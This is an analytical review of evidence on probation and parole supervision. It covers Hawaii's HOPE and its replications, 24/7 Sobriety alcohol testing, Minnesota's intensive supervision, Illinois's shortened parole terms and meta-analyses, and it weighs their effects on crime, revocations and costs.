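The Philadelphia trial of high-risk men combined closer surveillance with strict punishment. Some advocates of close supervision think programs fail because they punish violations badly. Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, argue that ordinary probation detects too few violations, responds late or never, and is too harsh when it does respond, with months or years in prison. A Hawaii program called HOPE instead gave people a few days in jail for every violation. In its first trial, HOPE more than halved the share of people arrested. Later trials of similar programs in five other places found no clear reduction in arrests, although drug use probably fell in some of them. Programs that test drunk drivers for alcohol seem to do better, possibly because drinking is part of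 the offence they try to prevent.

### How HOPE works

In ordinary probation, an officer seeking a revocation has to write a report of several pages, often covering months of violations. Officers therefore let most violations pass, and the people they supervise learn that breaking a rule usually has no consequences. As violations multiply, officers and courts can deal with an even smaller share. Hawken and Kleiman conclude that high violation rates tend to sustain themselves.

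Judge Steven Alm started HOPE, short for Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement, in Honolulu in October 2004. It works like this:

1. **Warning hearing.** The judge tells people in open court that every violation will send them to jail, and that they could still go to prison for years if they keep breaking the rules.
2. **Random testing.** Each person has a colour and phones a hotline every morning. If the hotline announces that colour, the person must come in for a drug test by 2 pm. Testing starts at about six times a month and becomes less frequent after two months of good behaviour.
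3. **Arrest.** Anyone who fails a test goes into custody on the spot. If someone misses a test or an appointment, the judge issues a warrant immediately and police go looking for them.
4. **Hearing.** The probation officer fills in a two-page form and faxes it to the judge. Most hearings take place within 72 hours, and they last less than seven minutes on average.
5. **Short jail stay.** The usual penalty is a few days, which people with jobs can serve at weekends. Further violations bring longer stays.
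6. **Treatment for those who keep failing.** People can ask for drug treatment at any time, but the court orders it only after repeated violations.

The form is a request for the judge to modify the terms of probation rather than revoke it. Under these rules Ray, the invented probationer, would have spent a few days in jail after his failed test in July instead of getting a warning. After failing again in October, he would have spent somewhat longer in jail, and he would probably have been home by November.

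A court can jail people for every violation only if there are few violations, so Alm began with about 35 people. The program grew to 1,500 over four years as violation rates fell.

### The original Hawaii trial

HOPE's pilot group failed 53% of their drug tests in the three months before they entered the program, but only 4% over the following six months. Officers had chosen people partly because they had recently failed tests, and people chosen at a bad moment often improve without help, so the program may not explain all of the drop.

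A randomized trial in 2007 dealt with that problem. Officers at Honolulu's general probation office, who supervised 176 people each on average, listed the people they thought most likely to fail. The researchers then randomly assigned 330 of them to HOPE and 163 to ordinary probation. Hawken and Kleiman report these results after one year, all statistically significant:

| Outcome | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
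|---|---|---|
| Appointments missed | 9% | 23% |
| Drug tests failed | 13% | 46% |
| People with a new arrest | 21% | 47% |
| People with a revocation | 7% | 15% |
| Average days of incarceration imposed | 138 | 267 |

The controls failed drug tests far more often than people in HOPE, even though they knew their test dates and could stop using drugs beforehand, while HOPE's tests were random. A detection effect would have produced the opposite result. Incapacitation can't easily explain the HOPE group's lower arrest rate, because judges sentenced that group to only about half as much time behind bars as the controls.

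The difference in arrests was 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 17 to 35). *Project HOPE*, an article on the program, says skeptics of zero tolerance would have expected closer supervision to get people into more trouble with the courts.

The advantage shrank over time. Hawken, Kulick and colleagues (2016), in *HOPE II*, followed up the program over about six years. Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment*, cite its finding that 42% of the HOPE group and 47% of the controls had a new charge, which was not a significant difference. The HOPE group still had fewer revocations (13% compared with 27%) and fewer new charges per person, mainly because of fewer drug charges.

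Within one year, 47% of the controls had been arrested, and within six years the same share had a new charge, which is odd because the total should have grown. The later study counted charges instead of arrests, so many of the first-year arrests may never have led to a charge. If so, the original 26-point gap probably overstated the difference in serious crime.

### The same program in four counties

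By January 2015, HOPE or a similar program was running in 28 states. The federal government had meanwhile paid for a larger test in Saline County, Arkansas; Essex County, Massachusetts; Clackamas County, Oregon; and Tarrant County, Texas. Researchers randomly assigned 743 people to HOPE and 761 to ordinary probation. On average, the participants were 31 years old and had seven previous arrests.

The counties followed the model fairly closely, though they had more difficulty with speed. In every county, at least 91% of violations led to a sanction, usually jail, and the average jail sanction was four to six days. Only 37% to 66% of violations, depending on the county, led to a hearing within three days, but more than three-quarters of violators had one within a week.

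| Outcome | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| Drug tests, total | 26,991 | 4,942 |
| Drug-related violations, total | 2,107 | 915 |
| Any violation | 89% | 82% |
| Missed a visit to their officer | 30% | 44% |
| Went to jail | 82% | 56% |
| Average days in jail | 47 | 33 |
| Went to residential treatment | 33% | 11% |
| New arrest | 40% | 44% |
| Revocation | 25% | 22% |
| New conviction | 28% | 26% |

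The four-point difference in arrests has a 95% confidence interval from about 9 points fewer under HOPE to 1 point more. That range includes a modest benefit, but not one as large as Hawaii's. *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2016) found a significant reduction only in drug-related arrests, and only in one county.

Revocations were more common under HOPE in two of the four counties. Survival models, which compare the time until an event, showed that revocations came sooner under HOPE in Arkansas and Oregon and later in Texas. According to CrimeSolutions, HOPE participants averaged 0.5 new convictions each and the controls 0.3, a significant difference, although similar shares of the two groups had at least one.

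### Less drug use without clearly less crime

HOPE participants took more than five times as many drug tests as the controls but had only 2.3 times as many drug-related violations. They had 8 violations per 100 tests, compared with 19 for the controls. The lower rate could mean that HOPE participants used drugs less, or that officers on ordinary probation mostly tested people they already suspected.

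The researchers had a better kind of measure, which RAND's trials lacked. They took mouth swabs from people in both groups at follow-up interviews 6 and 12 months after enrolment, so the amount of official testing didn't affect the results. Lattimore and colleagues found fewer positive swabs in the HOPE group. However, only about 35% of participants completed each follow-up interview, and the researchers swabbed only people living in the community. Some of HOPE's heaviest drug users were probably in jail or residential treatment at the time, which would make the program look better.

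If drug use did fall, arrests should have fallen too, to the extent that drugs were causing the crimes. Suppose HOPE cut drug use by a third, and a quarter of arrests were for crimes that people would not have committed without drugs. The share of people arrested would then fall by about 8%, from 44% to 40%. The trial found this difference, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size.

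Deterrence may also have been weak. Most participants who gave detailed interviews said they hadn't thought much about punishment before breaking a rule, although some became more careful over time. Some said they were complying only until their probation ended. Others had come to depend on the random tests to stay sober and worried about what would happen without them.

Some participants lost their jobs because they had to leave work for a drug test. But HOPE participants were more likely than the controls to hold a job with formal pay at 12 months, so the testing does not seem to have reduced employment overall.

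Hawken and Kleiman had estimated that HOPE saved over $6,000 per person per year in incarceration, for an extra $1,400 in program costs. *Economic Evaluation of the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment*, by Cowell, Barnosky and colleagues, compared costs for 625 participants over 24 months and found no savings in the four counties. HOPE cost an average of $14,735 per person, and ordinary probation cost $11,413. The difference came mostly from the additional jail and treatment under HOPE.

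### Why Hawaii may have been different

Ordinary probation left more room for improvement in Hawaii than in the four mainland counties. Officers in Hawaii could either encourage someone to comply or ask for a revocation, and Alm warned probationers of prison terms of 5, 10 or 20 years. In at least two of the mainland counties, revocation meant 90 days in prison at most, so the threat was weaker and avoiding revocations saved the state less. Two counties revoked probation for only 9% and 13% of their controls. In one county, officers could already impose short jail stays without a judge.

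Alm's explanation is that the counties tested only part of his model. He told the evaluators that HOPE's penalties were meant to support a strong rehabilitation program, in which officers use counselling techniques to motivate offenders and match services to each one's risks and needs. Hawaii's probation officers all had master's degrees in social work and training in such techniques. Hawken and Kleiman had warned in 2009 that the program might not work without them.

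Lattimore and colleagues reply that the federal call for applicants described a program of sanctions and didn't mention this approach. They also say that at least two of the counties already based ordinary probation on risks and needs, and that officers in at least one of them struggled to continue doing so while meeting HOPE's requirements. Alm could still be right that the combination works better, because the trial didn't measure how much rehabilitation people received. But if he is right, swift penalties alone don't explain Hawaii's results.

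Poor advice is a less likely explanation, because Hawken led the team that trained and advised the four counties, and Alm joined some of its visits.

### Delaware's trial and the pooled results

Delaware's Decide Your Time program used principles similar to HOPE's but was not a copy of it. According to CrimeSolutions, participants called in daily and took random weekly drug tests. A first failure meant four days in a secure center for probation violators, Saturday treatment sessions and two tests a week. A second added a 6 pm curfew, and a third meant five more days in the center. Another failure led to a formal hearing before a judge. Participants who stayed clean for three months moved to monthly reporting.

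In *Decide Your Time*, O'Connell, Brent and Visher (2016) randomly assigned 400 high-risk drug users to a program of swift and certain penalties or to standard probation. After 18 months they found no significant difference in arrests, drug use or completion of probation. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error on arrests is about 10 percentage points, so the trial would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as Hawaii's but could have missed a smaller one.

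The drug result is hard to interpret because the researchers measured whether people failed an official test, and people who are tested more often are more likely to fail at least once. If similar shares of both groups failed, the more heavily tested group may have used drugs less.

Some studies without random assignment are more favourable. CrimeSolutions' *Probation* reports that participants in Michigan's Swift and Sure program reoffended less than a comparison group, though they did not commit fewer violent crimes. A Texas court for gang members reduced revocations but not arrests. Washington State sent fewer people to prison after it adopted swift sanctions, but it legalized marijuana during the same period, which may explain some of the drop.

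*Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs* (2024), a meta-analysis by Pattavina and colleagues, combines 24 evaluations from 18 studies. The average effect on recidivism was small but statistically significant, at −0.058. Where roughly half of people would otherwise reoffend, this means about 6 fewer per 100 if the figure is a correlation, or about 3 fewer if it is a standardized difference in means. Either reduction would be compatible with the four-county result. The effect did not vary much with the type of program or the quality of the study, so the better results in places such as Michigan are not clear evidence of a better design.

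Pattavina and colleagues concluded that this evidence was too weak to justify continued government funding for the programs in their current form, at least as a way to reduce recidivism. The Niskanen Center, a think tank that supports HOPE-type programs, recommends extending funding for those that evaluations have found effective. This is reasonable if those programs really are better, but the results of the 24 evaluations vary partly by chance, so some programs would look effective even if all of them had the same small effect.

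Lattimore and colleagues offer a more modest defence, which is that courts can enforce the rules consistently, with short penalties, without endangering the public. People who value compliance for its own sake may find that enough. The criminologist Francis Cullen and his colleagues object to the aim itself, because they see HOPE as zero-tolerance supervision that turns probation into another form of policing.

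### Testing drunk drivers for alcohol

The 24/7 Sobriety programs apply the same idea to a narrower problem. South Dakota began the first one in 2005 for people arrested for drunk driving. Participants take a breath test every morning and evening or wear a bracelet that detects alcohol, and those who fail normally go straight to jail for a day or two. Beau Kilmer and colleagues at RAND reported in 2013 that after counties adopted the program, repeat drunk-driving arrests fell by 12% and domestic violence arrests by 9%. Their evidence on traffic crashes was mixed.

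North Dakota later adopted a similar program. CrimeSolutions reports that drunk-driving arrests fell by roughly 9% in counties that used it, compared with counties that did not. The effect on participants may have been much larger, because the county figures include drivers who were never in the program. If participants would otherwise have made up a quarter of the arrests, their arrests would have had to fall by 36% to lower the county total by 9%.

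A detection effect is less of a problem here than in the RAND trials, because police catch drunk drivers on the road, and a breath test at a testing site doesn't raise their chance of being caught there. The main weakness is that neither state assigned counties to the program at random. Counties that adopted it may have been taking drunk driving more seriously in other ways, or their police may have made fewer traffic stops.

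Alcohol testing also comes closer to certain detection than HOPE's drug testing. If a single use of a drug is detectable for three days, six random tests a month have about a 49% chance of detecting it. Alcohol leaves the body much faster, but with two breath tests a day, someone who drinks heavily in the evening will often fail the next morning. The penalty also comes sooner. A failed breath test can lead to jail within the hour, while many people in the four HOPE counties waited more than three days for a hearing.

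24/7 programs also target a behaviour more closely tied to harm than the violations HOPE punished. Drunk driving requires drinking, so if participants drink a third less often, drunk driving could fall by about as much. HOPE punished drug use and missed appointments in much the same way, but many burglaries and assaults have nothing to do with drugs, and missed appointments cause no direct harm. The fall in domestic violence in South Dakota fits this explanation, because alcohol contributes to many such assaults.

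These comparisons don't show which feature matters most, because 24/7 programs differ from HOPE in several ways and also supervise different people. A driver with a steady job may fear a night in jail much more than someone with seven previous arrests, and might have responded just as well to a less demanding program.

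## Natural experiments when supervision rules changed

The South Dakota counties that chose to test drunk drivers may have differed from the rest in other ways. A natural experiment reduces this problem by using a rule change or cutoff that neither the offenders nor their officers chose. After Illinois halved supervision for people convicted of lesser felonies in 2022, far fewer returned to prison, and researchers detected no rise in crime. Most of the other American studies of this kind also found that extra supervision did little to reduce crime. The main exception is Minnesota, where people in the intensive program had fewer arrests and convictions than those on standard supervision, although many more went back to prison for technical violations.

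### How a rule change can stand in for a lottery

Suppose a state shortens parole from 12 months to 6 for everyone who leaves prison after 1 January. A man released on 30 December gets 12 months of parole, and one released on 3 January gets 6. If luck determines who is released just before the change and who just after, the two groups should be similar in every other way.

The simplest analysis compares people released before and after the rule changed. It fails if something else changed too, such as police making fewer arrests that year. Researchers can adjust for this by following a second group that the new rule didn't cover. If the arrest rate also fell by 5 percentage points in that group, they subtract 5 points from the fall in the group the rule did cover. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that arrest rates in the two groups would have changed by the same amount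 without the new rule.

If everyone with a risk score of 50 or more gets stricter supervision, people who score 49 and 51 are nearly alike but receive different treatment. A regression discontinuity design compares these two groups. The comparison reveals little about people who score 20 or 90, and it fails if officials adjust scores to move people across the cutoff.

Natural experiments can also go wrong if officials ignore the new rule or apply it slowly, because they then use their own judgment to decide whom it applies to. People may act early if they know a change is coming. A new supervision rule can also create or remove a detection effect.

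### Minnesota's program and its results

Minnesota has placed some released prisoners on intensive supervision since 1990. According to CrimeSolutions, the first phase involves house arrest, electronic monitoring and at least three face-to-face meetings a week. The minimum falls to two meetings in the second phase and one in the third, when a curfew replaces house arrest. Each phase lasts about four months. Participants must also spend 40 hours a week on work, education, training or treatment. State law allows two agents to supervise up to 30 people, or 15 each, fewer than in any of the California programs RAND tested.

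Until July 2018, placement in intensive supervision depended on a mix of offence type and risk. The state then switched to risk alone, making the program mandatory for people with at least a 30% predicted risk of violent reoffending over three years, and for those above a similar threshold for sex offences. A high-risk man whose offence had not qualified under the old rules might therefore have received standard supervision if he left prison in May 2018 but intensive supervision if he left that September.

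Duwe and McNeeley (2021) summarize their article *The Effects of Intensive Post-Release Correctional Supervision on Recidivism* in a London School of Economics blog post. The article covers 1,818 people released in 2018, with 1,423 in the intensive program and 395 on standard supervision. The follow-up lasted one to two years.

The results are changes in the hazard, the rate at which people who have not yet had an event, such as an arrest, go on to have one. A hazard ratio of 0.62 means this rate was 38% lower in the intensive group. The ratios below are converted from the published percentages.

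| First event after release | Change under intensive supervision | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Any arrest | −38% | 0.62 |
| Any conviction | −28% | 0.72 |
| Felony conviction | −34% | 0.66 |
| Violent or sexual conviction | −34% | 0.66 |
| Revocation for a technical violation | nearly +150% | about 2.5 |

All five differences were statistically significant. Arrests fell even though any increase in detection from the agents' unannounced visits to homes and workplaces would have raised them.

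### Whether revocation explains the fall in arrests

The intensive program sent many more people back to prison, where they couldn't be arrested for new crimes in the community. Duwe and McNeeley analysed revocation as a separate outcome and included its cost in their budget, but their summary doesn't describe any adjustment for the time people then spent in prison. CrimeSolutions lists adjustments for risk scores, the date of the policy change and whether each person met the new criteria.

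As a rough illustration, suppose 16 of every 100 people on standard supervision go back to prison for technical violations, halfway through the year on average, and stay until it ends. Together, the 100 people spend 92 years free instead of 100. If 40 of every 100 go back under intensive supervision, that group spends 80 years free. Its arrests would then be about 13% lower than the standard group's even if supervision changed nobody's behaviour.

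If the people who break rules also offend twice as often as everyone else, the gap grows to about 19%, half of the reported fall in arrests. Removing people who offend at the average rate could explain the whole fall only if the program had sent every participant back to prison by the middle of the year, compared with 40% of the standard group. Shorter prison stays would make the effect smaller. *Life After Prison*, a leaflet from the Minnesota Justice Research Center, which campaigns for reform, says that people whose supervision fails often spend only a short time in prison.

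Evidence from neighbouring Wisconsin also suggests a partial effect. *Explaining Male Sex Offender Recidivism* (2025) covers 196,468 releases of men from prison. Men convicted of sex offences had fewer new convictions overall than other men, but more revocations without a new sentence. Accounting for those revocations narrowed the gap in convictions but did not close it.

In Michigan, Franco, Harding and colleagues found that re-imprisoning people for technical violations mostly prevented low-severity crime. If that holds in Minnesota, re-imprisoning violators is unlikely to explain a 34% fall in violent convictions.

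Revocation could also distort the figures in a way that adjusting for time in prison would not correct. An agent who finds stolen goods during a home visit can have an offender returned to prison for breaking his supervision conditions, and the prosecutor may then see no need to charge him. It is unclear how often this happened in Minnesota.

### Minnesota's two groups were not alike

A more serious weakness is that the people on standard supervision were already more likely to reoffend. Their average predicted risk of violent reoffending was 37.2%, compared with 24.1% for the intensive group, and their predicted risk of a felony was 68.8%, compared with 60.4%. The intensive group should therefore have had fewer arrests even if the program had no effect.

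This imbalance probably came from how the study chose its participants. According to CrimeSolutions, people on standard supervision entered the sample only if they met the new, risk-based criteria. The intensive group also included people whom officials had placed under the old criteria, many of whom would have scored too low for the new ones.

Duwe and McNeeley used statistical models to adjust for the risk scores, but the adjustment works only if people with the same scores would have reoffended at the same rate. Offence type helped determine placement before July 2018, and apart from the score for sex offences, it isn't among the adjustments CrimeSolutions lists. If people convicted of the more serious offences reoffend less than their scores predict, the estimated effect of the program would include the difference.

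Officials also departed from the rule. The state phased in the new criteria gradually, so some high-risk people still got standard supervision after July. MNJRC describes Connor (a pseudonym), who had served more than 20 years for his part in a violent crime. He scored in the range for standard supervision but was placed in the intensive program, probably because county officials thought his offence called for it.

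A stronger test would take everyone who met the new criteria but not the old ones and compare those released before July with those released afterwards, whatever supervision they received. The comparison would then depend on the rule change rather than on the officials' choices.

In 1995, Elizabeth Deschenes and colleagues, including Turner and Petersilia, published an experiment on an earlier form of the Minnesota program and found no such benefit. That version had no statistically significant effect on recidivism, technical revocations or days in prison, according to *Minnesota's Enhanced Supervision Release Program*, an entry in the Inter-American Development Bank's evidence database. The follow-up was 12 months, according to CrimeSolutions. The newer program may be better, but Duwe and McNeeley both work for the department that runs it, so an independent replication would be valuable.

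### Minnesota's costs and benefits

The intensive program cost Minnesota an estimated $6.6 million more a year than standard supervision, and the extra revocations cost another $2.4 million. Duwe and McNeeley estimated that it prevented 215 offences that would have cost an average of $73,737 each, for a benefit of $15.9 million. The net gain was therefore $6.9 million.

The program breaks even if it prevents about 122 offences, or 57% of the estimated number. Duwe and McNeeley calculate that if participants had been responsible for half as many reconvictions, the gain would have become a loss of nearly $1 million. The high average cost per offence also depends on some of the crimes being violent.

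The calculation already includes the cost of the extra imprisonment, so it doesn't matter whether fear of punishment or time in prison prevented the crimes. But it overstates the savings if some of the offences took place and weren't prosecuted. It also puts no value on the freedom of people who went back to prison for breaking rules.

Minnesota has since revised the program. Participants can now earn lighter supervision by taking part in treatment and other activities, instead of waiting for a phase to end. MNJRC reports that supervisors have seen more people join these activities, but the state has not yet published results on revocations or crime.

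### Illinois cut supervision from 12 months to 6

The Illinois reform shortened supervision but did not make it less strict. Most prisoners in Illinois serve a fixed term followed by mandatory supervised release, which works like parole. Felonies run from Class X, the most serious, through Classes 1 to 4.

The state's SAFE-T Act, passed in 2021, changed many parts of criminal law. On 6 December 2022, an amendment to it cut the standard supervision period for Class 3 and 4 felonies from 12 months to 6. The change took effect the same day and covered everyone released from then on, regardless of when they were sentenced. People released after serving time for Class 1 and 2 felonies still got 12 months if they were sentenced after 1 July 2021.

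In the working paper *The Impacts of Parole Supervision*, Brinkman, Jordan and Neal (2026) compared 3,312 people released from Class 3 and 4 sentences with 1,054 released from Class 1 and 2 sentences. They left out anyone released between 6 and 31 December because the state's records still showed 12-month terms for people who served no more than 6 months.

Because the change happened quickly, prosecutors were less likely to have altered the groups by charging people differently. Few people arrested after the amendment would have been convicted, imprisoned and released in time to enter the study. Of almost 1,800 participants with matching court records in Cook County, which includes Chicago, prosecutors had charged only six after 6 December.

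The table gives the percentage of people with each outcome within a year of release, according to the type of their first return to prison. The last column is the change for Classes 3 and 4 minus the change for Classes 1 and 2.

| First return to prison | Classes 3–4, before | Classes 3–4, after | Classes 1–2, before | Classes 1–2, after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reason | 22.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 | 22.4 | −8.8 |
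| Technical revocation | 14.8 | 8.4 | 14.1 | 17.2 | −9.5 |
| New crime | 7.4 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 5.2 | +0.7 |

After adjusting for personal characteristics, offence class and month of release, Brinkman and colleagues estimated that the reform cut returns to prison by about 10 percentage points. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they describe the result as a fall of 41 to 45% within one year. That figure covers returns to prison for any reason, so it should not be read as a fall in crime.

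The estimated fall in returns depends partly on the comparison group. Returns among people in Classes 3 and 4 dropped by 7 points, or about 32%. The rest of the raw estimate comes from a small rise in Classes 1 and 2, which was not statistically significant and may have been chance. An analysis without the comparison group still found a clear drop.

Brinkman and colleagues also tested whether the two groups had followed parallel trends before the reform, and found no sign that the trends differed. The test was not very sensitive because the comparison group had only about 77 people a month.

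The timing also supports the idea that the end of supervision caused the change. The gap in returns was small and not significant before the sixth month, when the shorter supervision terms began to end, and it then grew until the eleventh month.

### How certain the Illinois result on crime is

The study's main measure of crime was a return to prison for a new offence, which can miss crimes that end in probation. Brinkman and colleagues therefore matched 1,784 people released to Cook County to local court records. They measured the share who were convicted of a new felony or returned to prison for a new crime within 15 months. They estimated that the reform lowered this share by 1.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

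The raw figures are less reassuring than that estimate. Counts in the paper's appendix imply that the share with a new crime rose from 15.3% to 18.2% among people whose supervision became shorter. The estimate is negative because the share rose more in the comparison group, from 12.4% to 17.8%. The comparison group had only 467 people, so the margin of error on the raw difference is nearly 8 points either way. The statewide figures are more precise, but they can't rule out an increase of about 4 points in returns for new crimes, from a starting rate of 7.4%.

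The study is therefore strong evidence that shorter supervision keeps people out of prison, and weaker evidence that it does so without increasing crime.

Even so, a large increase would be surprising. The reform kept about 10 more people in every 100 out of prison, often for only a few months each. If those 10 people were free for an extra four months and were three times as likely as average to return to prison for a new crime, they would add less than one such return per 100 people released, which is too small a change for the study to have detected.

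Brinkman and colleagues offer the bolder explanation that ending supervision also improves behaviour. Supervision can make it harder to find housing and work. A longer term may also weaken the incentive to obey the law, because someone who behaves perfectly for six months can still go back to prison for a technical violation in the seventh. A later version of *The Impacts of Parole Supervision* develops a theory of how shorter terms could reduce crime.

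The evidence for this effect is thin. In a model that estimated the risks of revocation and new crime separately, returns for new crimes fell by about half once the scheduled term ended, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). According to the working paper, supervision may also help police detect crimes. In that case, returns for new crimes could fall when supervision ends even if people offend just as much. The Cato brief omits this possibility and attributes the unchanged overall rate to less crime.

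### What technical revocations in Illinois involved

When police in Illinois arrest a parolee for a new crime, the state may return him to prison at once and record a technical revocation. A court may convict him of that crime months later. Brinkman and colleagues searched later records for such cases and moved them to the new-crime category, but some were still counted as technical revocations.

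For 271 people in the Cook County sample, the first return to prison still counted as a technical revocation. Of these, 214 (79%) also had a new court case in the county within 15 months of release, compared with 18% of people who didn't return to prison. Some of the cases may have begun after the revocation, and many were misdemeanours or ended without a conviction. But the figures suggest that technical revocations there typically involved more than a missed appointment.

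Among people whose supervision became shorter in Cook County, the technical revocation rate fell by almost 11 percentage points, but only about 4 of those points came from people with no new court case. Another 3 came from people with a new felony conviction, some of whom now went to prison on a new sentence instead. Because of the reform, an arrest alone no longer sent many of the others back to prison.

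### What Illinois could save

Brinkman and colleagues used their model to estimate that 24% of people convicted of the lesser felonies would return to prison within 15 months if they were supervised for 12 months, compared with 14.6% if supervised for 6 months and 10% if supervised for 3. The last estimate is the least certain because the state hasn't tried a 3-month term.

They estimate that halving the current terms for Classes 1 to 4 would save about $65 million a year, including $50 million from closing a prison. They add $118 million for the time that 900 people would no longer spend in prison, valuing all 24 hours of the day at the $15 minimum wage. Counting only a 40-hour working week would reduce the $118 million to about $28 million.

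The estimate doesn't include any cost for new crimes, because the study found no increase. At Minnesota's average cost of $73,737 per offence, about 880 additional crimes a year would cancel the $65 million saving.

### Risk-score cutoffs in Washington and Pennsylvania

Washington State used risk scores to decide how closely to supervise people after release. Georgiou (2014), in *Does increased post-release supervision of criminal offenders reduce recidivism?*, compared people just above and just below the cutoffs. Doleac and LaForest report that he found no effect of closer supervision at either of the two cutoffs he examined.

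This design avoids the main problem in Minnesota, because people on either side of a cutoff have almost the same risk. But it compares neighbouring levels of supervision, so it can't show what would happen if someone moved from occasional meetings to house arrest. It also can't show whether supervision helps the people with the highest scores.

Parole officers may know things that a score leaves out. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, used the random assignment of parole officers to study the effects of overriding the recommended supervision level near a cutoff. When officers chose a higher level, recidivism consistently fell. Extra supervision could therefore help the people officers choose for it, even if it does nothing for the average person near the cutoff.

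Pennsylvania's results are harder to interpret. An early analysis by LaForest, described in his review with Doleac, found that people who met their officers once a month returned to prison less than similar people who met them twice a month, and also less than people who met them only once every three months. But returns to prison include both new crimes and technical violations. *Parole Supervision on the Margins* (LaForest-Tucker, 2024) is a later version of this research. According to Brinkman and colleagues, it found more violations under closer supervision and little effect on arrests.

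### States that added or removed supervision

Some reforms extended supervision to people who would otherwise have had none. North Carolina's 2011 reforms introduced nine months of supervision after release for lower-level prisoners. Abigail Banan and David Macdonald found that this raised the share who returned to prison within a year by 15 percentage points. Returns with a new conviction fell, but about a quarter of the people under supervision went back to prison for breaking its conditions. According to Doleac and LaForest, an earlier version of the study found only a slight drop in new crimes and no long-term difference between the supervised and unsupervised groups.

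North Carolina's pattern resembles Minnesota's, with fewer new crimes and many more technical revocations. The lack of a long-term difference suggests that supervision may have postponed some crimes by putting people in prison, without changing how they behaved after release.

Kansas, by contrast, abolished post-release supervision for some people convicted of minor offences. Ryan Sakoda found that far fewer of them returned to prison and that returns with a new conviction did not increase. A 2011 California law sharply restricted the use of prison for technical parole violations. Magnus Lofstrom and Steven Raphael found that the prison population fell within a year, with little evidence of more crime.

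In Georgia, Mariyana Zapryanova used cutoffs in the parole board's guidelines and differences between judges to study whether more time on parole affects returns to prison. Extra time had no effect. In Illinois, by contrast, longer supervision clearly led to more returns. One possible reason for the difference is that Georgia revoked parole less readily.

### Why Minnesota's results are different

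| State | People affected | Supervision compared | New crime | Returns to prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Mostly high-risk | Intensive or standard | 38% lower arrest hazard | Technical revocation hazard about 2.5 times as high |
| Illinois | Lesser felonies | 12 months or 6 | No detectable difference | Higher with 12 months |
| North Carolina | Lower-level prisoners | Nine months or none | Slightly lower at first | Higher with supervision |
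| Kansas | Minor offences | Some or none | No detectable difference | Higher with supervision |
| Washington | People near two cutoffs | Higher or lower level | No detectable difference | Not reported separately |

Part of Minnesota's advantage is probably an artefact of unequal groups and extra time in prison, but its program also differed from the others in ways that could matter. Illinois ended ordinary supervision six months early for people convicted of lesser felonies. Minnesota put people under house arrest in the first months after release and required frequent meetings and 40 hours of activity a week. Intensive supervision soon after release could help people even if the last months of ordinary supervision do not.

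Higher risk alone doesn't explain the difference, because the men chosen in Philadelphia were also high-risk, and weekly meetings there had no detectable effect on new charges. Minnesota's supervision was much tighter, and the most favourable result in the RAND trials also came from an unusually demanding program, in Ventura County. Two examples are too few to show that supervision starts to work above some level of intensity, especially since Minnesota's comparison was so uneven.

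The required work and treatment may matter more than the surveillance. A man who spends 40 hours a week at a job or in training has less time to offend, and he may earn money and meet people who don't commit crimes. Minnesota imposed these requirements and the surveillance together, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

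## Surveillance with and without treatment in pooled studies

Many programs, like Minnesota's, combine surveillance with treatment, so researchers have pooled studies to try to separate the effects of the two. In these analyses, surveillance alone has almost no average effect on crime. Programs that add treatment do better in one large analysis, but not in another that relied mainly on randomized trials. The best single test comes from Philadelphia, where therapy classes modestly reduced new charges among high-risk men under intensive supervision.

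### How a meta-analysis combines results

A meta-analysis averages the results of separate studies. Studies report results in different ways, so the analyst first converts each result to a common scale, called an effect size. More precise studies then get more weight. In the simplest version, a study's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved the result. Suppose one trial has an effect of −0.10 with a standard error of 0.05, and another has an effect of +0.10 with a standard error of 0.10. The first gets four times the weight of the second, and the weighted average is −0.06.

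One common effect size is the standardized difference, where zero means no effect and a negative number means less crime in the program group. If half of offenders would reoffend without the program, an effect of −0.10 means about 4 fewer reoffenders per 100.

Another measure is the odds ratio. If 40 of 100 people on routine supervision break a rule, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. If 50 of 100 do so in an intensive program, the odds are 50 to 50, or 1. The odds ratio is 1 ÷ 0.67, or 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 favours the program.

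Pooling studies reduces the influence of chance, but it doesn't remove bias. If ten evaluations all compare low-risk participants with higher-risk controls, their average will be precise but will make the program look more effective than it is.

### Washington State's two estimates

The Washington State Institute for Public Policy (WSIPP), which does research for the state's legislature, analysed two kinds of intensive supervision program separately. *Intensive supervision (surveillance only)* covers programs without added treatment. *Intensive supervision (surveillance and treatment)* covers programs that also provided services such as drug treatment, therapy or life skills training. Participants averaged 12 face-to-face contacts a month in both sets of studies, so the frequency of contact doesn't explain the difference in results.

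| | Surveillance only | Surveillance with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes pooled | 14 | 17 |
| People in the programs | 2,094 | 3,078 |
| Effect on crime (95% interval) | −0.005 (−0.085 to +0.075) | −0.156 (−0.240 to −0.072) |
| Added cost per person | $131 | $995 |
| Net benefit per person | $115 | $7,924 |
| Chance that benefits exceed costs | 51% | 100% |

The dollar figures are in 2023 prices. If half of offenders would otherwise reoffend, the treatment estimate means 6 or 7 fewer reoffenders per 100. The surveillance-only estimate is very close to zero, with an interval that extends only 3 or 4 reoffenders per 100 in either direction.

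The cost figures are much less reliable. WSIPP assumed that intensive supervision raises the cost of dealing with violations by 10%, and it seems to have added nothing for the extra officers that small caseloads require. It also increases every program's cost by about half to account for the economic harm of raising taxes. On that basis, surveillance alone breaks even only if it costs at most about $210 extra per person, while surveillance with treatment can cost up to about $6,300 extra. RAND's programs cost about $2,500 more than routine supervision, or very roughly $6,000 in 2023 prices. At that price, surveillance alone would lose a lot of money, and the treatment programs would do little better than break even.

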